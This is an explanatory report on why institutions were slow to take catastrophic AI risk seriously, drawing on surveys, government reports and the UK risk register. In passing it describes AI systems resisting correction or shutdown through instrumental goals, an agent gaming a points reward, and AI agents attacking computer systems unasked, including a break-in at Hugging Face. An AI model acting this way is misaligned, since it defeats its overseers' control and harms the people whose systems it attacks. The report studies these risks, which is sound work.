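# Why established institutions were slow to take catastrophic AI risk seriously

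## The warnings since 2000 and what counts as taking them seriously

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence kills or disrupts the lives of much or all of humanity, either because people lose control of an AI system or because someone misuses one. Its most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Since about 2000, a small group of writers and researchers has argued that advanced AI could cause such a catastrophe. Legislatures, militaries, churches, the United Nations and academic disciplines mostly ignored or dismissed the argument until 2023, and many acted on it only in 2025 and 2026, if at all. Whether that was negligence or reasonable caution depends partly on what the argument was, who was making it then, and what an institution would have had to do to count as taking it seriously.

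### The core argument

The argument starts by supposing that developers build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, including strategy, persuasion and the design of further AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good outlined how this could happen. A machine that can design better machines would produce a successor that is even better at designing them, and after enough rounds the machines would far exceed human ability.

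The trouble comes if the goals of such a system differ from ours, which can happen without anyone intending it. Developers must put a goal into a form that a machine can pursue, and they easily leave out what people take for granted. This has already happened on a small scale. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, assuming that this would teach it to win, but it learned to go round in circles collecting points. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a much larger case in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

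People can switch off and repair an ordinary faulty machine, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains why that might fail with AI. Almost any final goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and acquires resources. Philosophers call these instrumental goals because they are worth having only as means. A system that pursues them has a reason to resist correction, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone. If it is far better than people at planning, it will probably succeed. The result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer steer, correct or stop the system.

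Critics reject different parts of the argument for catastrophic AI risk. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts the claim about goals: she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The Brookings commentary grants that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend, but puts superintelligence a long way off. Different evidence would settle each disagreement, so the label "sceptic" is not very informative.

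Misuse is a separate danger, in which the AI does what its user wants and the user wants to do harm. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed an AI system built to design medicines, and it generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known weapon. Misuse and loss of control also have different remedies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that misuse depends on what safeguards a developer builds and how it tests them. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well anyone can examine its inner workings, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

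Many critics say that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, such talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns both the debate and legislation towards the future, so present harms go unaddressed. They find no evidence that the talk increases investment. The success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, explains the investment more simply, and probably much of the alarm as well. The objection is about priorities, so someone could accept all of it and still think the risk of extinction is real.

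These distinctions affect how institutions should be scored. A parliament that regulates biased hiring software has responded to AI, perhaps very well, but not to the risk of losing control of it. An army that prepares for AI-designed pathogens has responded to misuse. Counting either as a response to the core argument would make the institutional record look better than it is.

### The warnings, 2000 to 2026

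In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Joy feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could each lead to human extinction, because their products could copy themselves. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He worried more about a rival species than about the badly specified goals discussed above.

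That same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a system human values would be difficult, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

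Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the subject its vocabulary. It defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An official reading the paper that year would have found "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a list of sudden endings, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. Bostrom tried to put the list in rough order of probability.

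University centres followed, first Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, then the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. In 2014 Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, with its much-repeated example of a machine that makes paper clips at everyone's expense. That year the physicist Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark also warned that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

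In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publicly asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments. In May the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Matt O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that the signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

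By 2026 many of the warnings were coming from inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of firms building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, spoke of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Days later Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), citing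 AI's growing part in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) presented all this as the revival of a long-running debate, which seems right. The Next Web likewise wrote that the argument was old, though it saw something new in the size of the reaction and the seniority of the people who echoed Coxon.

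### Five levels of response

Institutions say a great deal, and it is easy to mistake that for action. Five levels help to keep the two apart.

1. Mention: someone who speaks for the institution names the risk in a speech, a resolution or a report.
2. Inquiry: the institution sets out to learn something, for instance by holding hearings or commissioning a study.
3. Standing staff or body: some people have the risk as their continuing job, and still have it once the study is out.
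4. Money: the institution pays for work on the risk, beyond the cost of keeping its own office open.
5. Binding rule: somebody must behave differently or face a penalty.

The order is rough. A legislature can pass a law without ever keeping expert staff. The top level is also less open to some institutions than to others, since a church, for example, can bind only its own members. But in general, each level takes more effort than the one before and is harder to abandon quietly.

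The international AI summits show how governments can discuss a risk without binding anyone to act on it. Governments met in 2023 and 2024 with a focus on AI safety, but at the third summit, in Paris in 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, according to the Brookings commentary. A summit leaves behind no office whose staff must raise the subject again the next year and no budget that a minister would have to cut in public. It also doesn't require any company to change what it does. The next host can easily write a different agenda. Some of the governments that attended did go further, commissioning scientific reports and opening safety institutes, but these are evidence of seriousness only for the governments that fund them.

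Promises and bills fall short of the top level too. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the wider plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Members of Congress also responded to Coxon's warning. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and Representative Lori Trahan pointed to another, the FRONTIER Act, that would establish oversight of advanced models. Such a bill counts only as a mention until a committee takes it up.

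### Not hearing, rejecting, and not acting

An institution that does nothing may not have heard the argument. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that so few people had worked on existential risks because the gravest came from technologies that researchers had only begun to understand, because the subject was speculative and belonged to no one discipline, and because people dislike thinking about depressing things. Joy gave a commercial reason: "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers."

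Ignorance of the warnings is a believable explanation for most parliaments and churches in the early 2000s, but less so for the US government. Sid Karin, who directed a US supercomputing partnership, pointed out in a reply to Joy that Joy had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee and had since aired the same fears on CNN and at the Aspen Institute (Karin, 2000). Karin was not easily alarmed himself, but he had clearly noticed the "buzz". Ignorance explains very little after the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that in May the White House called in the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss near-term and long-term risks with the vice president.

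Other institutions heard the argument and rejected it. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" and said that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could deal with the harms. More often, critics have rejected the argument because they thought the danger was far off. The computer scientist Andrew Ng reportedly said in 2015 that worrying about existential risk from AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In July 2025 the Brookings commentary welcomed policymakers' turn to more urgent problems because, it said, there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. A year later *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the leading companies believed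 they could be close to automating that research. Rejecting a warning because the danger seems distant can be reasonable at the time, but that judgment needs to be rechecked fairly often.

People can also accept the argument without acting on it. Amodei had worked on AI's dangers since 2016, yet he thought the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He has also blamed governments for being slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. *Pacing the Frontier* instead points to the intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

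These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. If a parliament has no record of discussing the subject, its members may never have met the argument, or they may have heard it informally and dismissed it. The difference matters to anyone who wants a faster response next time, because a briefing paper helps legislators who have not heard the argument but not a defence ministry whose officials already understand the warning and expect a rival to build the technology anyway.

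### Six explanations and five kinds of institution

The delay has six possible explanations, and they can all be true. The simplest is that the evidence was too weak, so institutions were sensible to wait for systems they could examine. Another is that the risk was nobody's job, because it lay outside each institution's mandate (the matters that others authorise and expect it to deal with) or fell between its committees and departments. Interest in the subject may also have hurt careers and so kept worried people quiet; the Center for AI Safety said that it kept its 2023 statement short because people found such concerns difficult to voice. Officials who could not check a technical argument may have judged the speaker instead, and waited for people they trusted or for someone to show sincerity by giving up money, as Coxon did when he left two months before his shares would have vested. Those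 who gave the warnings may share the blame, if funders and advocates, many of them from effective altruism, kept others out. That movement tries to do the most good per unit of money or work, and it paid for much of the early research. Finally, companies and states may have believed the warnings but feared falling behind even more.

Academic disciplines, legislatures, militaries, the United Nations and churches are useful test cases because they face different obstacles to taking AI risk seriously. Legislators need majorities and face elections. Military planners routinely prepare for unlikely disasters, but they also have to watch their rivals. The United Nations can do little that its powerful members oppose. Tenured professors don't have to worry about voters or military rivals, but their work does have to pass peer review. Churches don't sell AI products and aren't in an arms race, and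 some are used to thinking in terms of centuries.

If competition explains most of the delay, churches and philosophy departments should have moved well before defence ministries did. If they were just as late, the cause is more likely to be something all five had in common, and thin evidence is the obvious candidate. The career explanation can be tested in a similar way, since a bishop's prospects do not depend on what machine-learning researchers think of him.

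## The case that the evidence was too weak

For most of the period since 2000, no existing machine resembled the one described in the warnings. AI in 2016 could label photographs, translate text or play a strategy game, but engineers had to build a separate system for each task. An official could follow every step of the core argument and still fairly ask what there was to study or regulate.

### Two expert verdicts from 2016

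In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The council thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years. It knew of the warnings, since the report described how machines might improve themselves until humans lost control or died out, but it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

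The council's main argument was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. This was a better reason than "this is too far off". If it was correct, officials didn't need to decide who was right about superintelligence, and waiting would do little harm. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

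The argument works only to the extent that the same remedies address both present and future dangers. Better computer security helps with both, but better privacy rules do little to stop a system that resists being switched off.

A month earlier, a panel of 17 experts had reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. They found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own, and the panel did not expect anyone to do so soon. It also thought that public fear could hinder safety work by slowing AI down or driving it underground. But nobody had asked the panel to assess the worst case, and its report covered life in a typical North American city up to 2030, leaving out military uses.

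The record of past forecasts also seemed to support the sceptics. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which were for general AI within the next 20 years. Another review found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

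If long-range forecasts are that poor, though, the forecast that general AI is decades away is unreliable too. The council itself noted that recent progress had surprised experts. On a popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%.

The council also asked researchers what would show that general AI was getting close. The researchers named three kinds of milestone. The first was success at broad, loosely defined tasks, such as a robot cleaning a house as well as a person does. The second was a single method doing work that had previously needed several. The third was progress on specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, where a model uses what it learned on one task to do another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into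 French, or to write poetry in Russian. The council recommended that a government subcommittee watch for such milestones and report to senior officials.

By 2023 nobody had the housecleaning robot, but chatbots such as ChatGPT could translate between many languages, write poems in them and write computer code, all with one method. At least two of the council's three signs had arguably appeared, so by its own standard the case for waiting was much weaker than in 2016.

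### What AI researchers expected

The largest body of evidence on expert opinion comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Different random groups answered different versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

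| Cause named in the question | 2022: people, median, mean | 2023: people, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. For a broader question, respondents assumed that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean 9%. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reports that the median was also 5% in the first survey of the series, in 2016.

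The typical AI researcher took the risk seriously at least as early as 2016, which counts against the claim that experts saw nothing to worry about. But the researchers' answers were not very consistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind, since the first is included in the second. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave higher figures. Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged.

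Answers about timing were even more sensitive to wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but when Grace and colleagues asked about every occupation, the date became 2116. The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey.

Only 15% of the people contacted for the AI Impacts survey took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that it includes several wordings, reports how much they matter, and compared respondents with non-respondents on the demographic details it could find. That comparison is useful, but it can't show whether worried people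 were more likely to reply.

In the newest survey of AI researchers, published in November 2026, more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, while 38% preferred faster progress. The earlier question covered all AI and didn't offer stopping as an option, so the comparison is loose, but opinion has probably shifted.

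Some alarming figures concern much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a late 2025 study in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A $100 billion financial loss was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts judged that only five risks would stay above 10% with practical safeguards.

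### What a 5% chance would justify

It may seem odd to act on a 5% chance of catastrophe when there is a 95% chance of avoiding one. The usual reply is to calculate each outcome's expected value by multiplying its probability by how good or bad it would be.

Suppose advanced AI is worth 1 unit if it goes well and −10 if it causes a catastrophe. (The 10 is invented, and anyone who counts future generations would make it far larger.) With a 5% chance of catastrophe, going ahead is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. A ban that worked would be worth 0, because it would prevent the catastrophe but give up the benefit, so on these numbers a ban is a mistake.

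If a study could reveal in advance whether the technology would be catastrophic, people could stop only when it would be. They would get the benefit 95% of the time and never suffer the loss, for an expected value of 0.95. The study would add 0.5, or half the full benefit of advanced AI, in a case where a ban made no sense. No real study is that good, but even one that detected a catastrophic technology only one time in ten, and never raised a false alarm, would add 0.05. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 5% of the benefit to get it.

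With the same stakes, a ban becomes worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes one in eleven, or about 9%. The survey's median answer about AI advances, 5%, is below that threshold. The mean answer to the same question, 16.2%, is above it, as is the median answer about loss of control. Studying the problem would be worthwhile at any of these three estimates.

### Unstable numbers

The calculation is only as good as the probability that goes into it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected when Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. She argued that such figures are not based on data, and that a percentage makes a wild claim sound scientific. Such percentages are easy to produce. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models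 answered the survey's first question. The models learned from what people have written, so their answer is hardly independent evidence.

Research on wording gives the objection more force. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower numbers. If advanced AI would bring $10 trillion in benefits, the perfect study above is worth $5 trillion at a probability of 5%. Divide the probability by a million and it is worth $5 million, and the study that works one time in ten is worth $500,000, perhaps enough to pay a few people for a year. An official who knows this has good reason to distrust a budget built on such an estimate. (AI researchers may be steadier than college graduates, and those who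 had thought more about the risk tended to give higher numbers.)

Another worry is that if a big enough disaster justifies action however unlikely it is, whoever imagines the worst disaster can claim the most money. Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology policy think tank, gave a US Senate forum the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and in her view halting physics research to rule that out would have been misguided. The comparison is imperfect because the median physicist did not give the black hole a 5% chance, as the median AI researcher surveyed did for an AI catastrophe.

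A minister who declines to estimate the risk and spends nothing on it is acting as if the probability were very low, and that assumption also needs evidence. Omaar was a sceptic, but because experts disagreed and policymakers couldn't know who was right, she proposed an institute that would define general AI, develop tests for it and prepare a plan in case someone built it. The institute would count as a standing body on the five-level scale.

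### Whether safety duties begin before a danger is probable

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks debates about likelihood often start in the wrong place. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. For Price, this puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to set the risk aside, so an expert who dismisses it must be sure enough to stake everyone's life on being right.

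A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price thinks its editors couldn't have had the expertise to be as certain as that advice required. He uses commercial aviation as a rough guide, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests that an acceptable risk to the whole species should be no higher. His other example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

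A sceptic can answer Price that a low bar lets in many possible disasters, and that his rule doesn't tell officials how to divide their time among them. False alarms can also do harm, as the Stanford panel feared. An emergency room can tolerate many false alarms because doctors know what a heart attack looks like and can test for it, but in 2016 nobody could run a comparable test on an AI system. The *Challenger* engineers were worried about a particular part that they had helped to design, and Price accepts that AI experts have a less direct link to the system they fear.

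Other sceptics think that early safety work is wasted. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared it to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes him and replies that safety methods may take longer to develop than the AI itself, in which case waiting for the AI would leave too little time to develop them.

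Price's argument is convincing against people who refused to discuss the subject at all, but weaker against the White House council, which recommended long-term research and watching for warning signs. If governments had seriously followed that advice, it would have been a reasonable response to an uncertain and possibly remote danger.

### Attention taken from present harms

The case for waiting is strongest when institutions could use the time for something better. By 2023, critics could point to harms that AI was already causing, which they didn't need a forecast to identify. In Swoboda and colleagues' summary of his argument, the philosopher David Thorstad adds that talk of extinction lets companies look responsible while they neglect the harm they already cause, and lets politicians distract from their own failures.

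Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of catastrophic AI risk has given technology executives control of the debate. Executives did sign the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did academics, politicians and members of civil society groups who had no stake in the companies. More investment in AI also doesn't have to mean neglecting present problems, since some of the money could go towards solving them.

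AI researchers worry about both kinds of risk. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of worsening inequality. This suggests that one person can hold both concerns, but a parliamentary committee may have time for only a few hearings a year, so hearings on superintelligence would leave less time for problems such as biased hiring software. Price grants that time and money are limited, but he thinks this is a reason to study the two kinds of risk together, particularly because decisions about today's AI may limit what people can do later.

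### What the two sides disagree about

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify the sceptics' reasons, which include that the danger is too distant, that we understand too little to worry yet, and that other problems come first. They treat all three as mistakes, which is unfair in the last case, because an institution with a fixed budget has to set priorities.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the risk close to zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction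 would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

Waiting for evidence is a problem for any institution because both sides can agree on what a new AI system does and still fit it into their own forecasts. Waiting works much better if people decide beforehand what counts as a warning sign, as the White House council tried to do in 2016.

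### What this explanation predicts

If thin evidence was the main cause of the delay, institutions should have responded when the evidence improved, no matter who presented it. An event like the AI agents' break-in at the software company Hugging Face in 2026 should carry the same weight whether a critic or a respected scientist reports it. The institutions that understand the technology best should also have responded first, with computer science departments ahead of parliaments and agencies with technical staff ahead of churches.

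The surveys give this some support. In 2016, 48% of AI researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more, and by 2023 the figure was 70%. Most of the rise had come by the 2022 survey, before ChatGPT was released, as one would expect if the people closest to the technology noticed first. However, people can be skilled at building AI without knowing the arguments about its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

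The extinction estimates fit this argument less well. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 and brought their forecast of human-level AI forward by 13 years, but their median estimates of the chance of extinction did not change. The shorter timeline alone should have made the question more urgent for governments, and several did begin to act in 2023. But the two open letters about AI risk came out in the same few months as GPT-4, so the timing can't show whether officials were responding to the new systems or to the people who signed the letters.

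## The case that it was nobody's job

An official convinced by the evidence would still have needed to know whom to tell. Departments and committees divide their work by subject, and losing control of an AI system overlaps with several mandates without fitting completely within any of them. The fault would be technical, which suggests a science ministry. A company would probably own the system, so business regulators might have a claim. Armed forces want the same technology, and the damage would cross borders. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing book from the Federation of American Scientists, lists economic competitiveness, national security, public administration and scientific research among the areas of US policy that AI is changing. Different agencies and congressional committees handle these areas, and each could reasonably assume that another was dealing with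 the worst case.

An institution may also work on only the part of a problem that it recognises. A cybersecurity agency that hears about dangerous AI will think of hackers using it, and a health ministry will think of engineered viruses. Every ministry in a government could therefore be working on AI while nobody works on loss of control.

### How a problem gets onto the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments take up a subject when people come to see a condition as a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window, and it may not last long.

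In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that small groups of specialists run many policy areas for years with little outside attention and little change. Then attention surges, new people get involved, and policy changes a great deal in a short time. The surge often creates institutions that continue after the public has lost interest.

Computer security went through this sequence in 1988. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), no agency was watching for a program that could spread across the internet by itself, because nobody had thought it plausible. Then a graduate student accidentally released one, the Morris worm, and in under 24 hours it brought a tenth of the early internet to a halt, including government and military machines. Everyone could now see the problem, and the remedy, a team of experts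 to call in an emergency, was easy to describe. The politics were easy too, since the Defense Department's research agency had the money and no industry stood to lose. The agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team, which became responsible for handling such emergencies.

Before 2023, warnings about AI had none of these advantages. Nothing comparable to the worm had happened, most proposals were for more research, and few voters were asking for action.

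Recognizing a problem and agreeing on the answer may not be enough to prevent it. The same commentary describes how scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet make heritable changes to human genes, but no binding rule stopped a Chinese scientist, who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. China later made such edits a crime.

### The UK's list of national risks

Some offices can't use a narrow mandate as an excuse, because their job is to deal with extreme risks. The British government has published a National Risk Register since 2008, based on a longer, classified assessment. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) describes how officials compiled the 2019 assessment, which had about 130 entries. Each department looked for dangers within its own policy area and wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each one. Officials then scored each scenario's likelihood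 and impact from one to five, with each extra point representing a tenfold increase. The likelihood score covered only the next two years. One department then led the planning for each scenario.

A two-year limit greatly lowers the likelihood score of a risk like AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is 0.05% a year, or 0.1% over two years and 0.25% over five. On the scale the government published in 2026, anything below 0.2% gets the lowest score, so the two-year figure scores one and the five-year figure scores two. The full 5% would be on the border between three and four. In 2019 most officials would have put the two-year figure even lower than 0.1%, close to zero, because they would have expected nearly all the danger to come in later decades.

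The impact score can't make up for this because it stops at five, so human extinction couldn't score higher than a pandemic, which already scores five. The scoring therefore can't reflect the expected-value argument for studying unlikely catastrophes.

Even so, a low likelihood score alone would not have kept AI off the register, which includes a national power failure that officials consider unlikely but catastrophic. Another difficulty was that AI did not look like an event. Stephen Cave, who directed a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, explained this to a House of Lords committee in January 2021 by comparing AI to steam power (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). A committee on the risks of steam 200 years ago might have tried to stop engines exploding, he said, and missed the industrialisation of warfare and the rise of communism and fascism. Cave also worried that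 giving each risk to one department, though sensible for accountability, encouraged departments to ignore one another.

The pandemic had just shown that departments could neglect a risk when another department was responsible for it. Influenza had been in the top category of national risks since 2010, and the health department was responsible for it. Charlotte Pickles, who ran a think tank, told the committee that some other departments had done almost no planning. The education department had no specific policy for a pandemic. Catastrophic AI risk was less familiar and no department was responsible for it, so it was even more likely to be neglected.

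The committee was unusually well placed to take AI seriously. One member, Lord Rees, had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and another, Lord Browne, was a visiting researcher there. The committee also took evidence on AI as one of its case studies. Yet its main recommendations were about the systems for handling all extreme risks. It wanted officials to look five years ahead, or 15 for slow-building or unlikely dangers, and called for an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience.

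The Lords debated the report in January 2023, more than a year after its publication. Lord Clement-Jones said he had joined the committee hoping to grapple with existential risks from technologies such as AI, but that it had found a government that rarely thought more than two years ahead. The minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, replied that the main focus would be on the next five years, declined to create the new office, and named AI alongside climate change as a "chronic" risk (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023).

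AI first appeared in the National Risk Register in 2023, with misinformation and lost economic competitiveness among the dangers, Tech Monitor reported. But in the same edition the UK Government (2023) narrowed the register to acute risks, meaning distinct events that might need an emergency response. The UK Government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks and has a chapter on AI.

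By July 2026 the period was five years for accidents and natural hazards but still two for deliberate attacks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). That edition had seven new entries, including a cyberattack on the water supply and severe disruption to the criminal justice system. None was about losing control of AI, even though officials had relaxed the two-year limit, so that limit can't have been the only obstacle.

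The government's approach has something in common with Cave's advice. Departments must now consider how AI and other chronic risks could make each acute risk worse. This suits a technology that changes many things gradually, but not loss of control. An AI system that escapes its operators could cause a sudden emergency, and somebody would need a plan for it. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was a small example of such an emergency.

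### A longer view in the United States

Congress set a much longer horizon in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried out the assessment at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. They examined the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. They considered how AI might contribute to some of the other disasters and whether it could disempower humanity.

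RAND's summary of the findings, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (October 2024), reported that the overall risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade.

This is decent evidence that the instructions officials are given affect their conclusions. American officials who had to look 30 years ahead ended up with a report that treated AI as a possible catastrophe in its own right, while British officials working with a shorter period and a list of emergencies did not. The comparison is imperfect because, although Congress passed the law before the open letters of 2023, RAND's researchers finished their work after them, when AI would have been hard to leave out of any such list.

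The assessment was also only an inquiry, the second of the five levels of response. It described the danger to the government without making anyone responsible for reducing it. In March 2026 it was still uncertain how effective the available laws and policies would be. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, other RAND researchers (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) asked 24 US experts which ones might help.

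### Whether a narrow mandate is an excuse

Institutions can work outside their usual mandates when their leaders want them to. Early in the pandemic, Rolls-Royce, which makes aircraft engines, joined a national effort to produce ventilators, and the armed forces took on logistics for civilian services. The British government also did not need a special office to form a view about AI. In its first National AI Strategy, published in 2021, it said that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* noted this with approval.

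The government also set the two-year limit itself. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the assessment, told the Lords committee that a shorter period allowed a more detailed account of each risk. That is true, but the statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman argued that governments have little reason to prepare for any one major disaster because it is unlikely to happen during their term. If they are right, ministers may prefer a narrow mandate because it spares them the expense of preparing.

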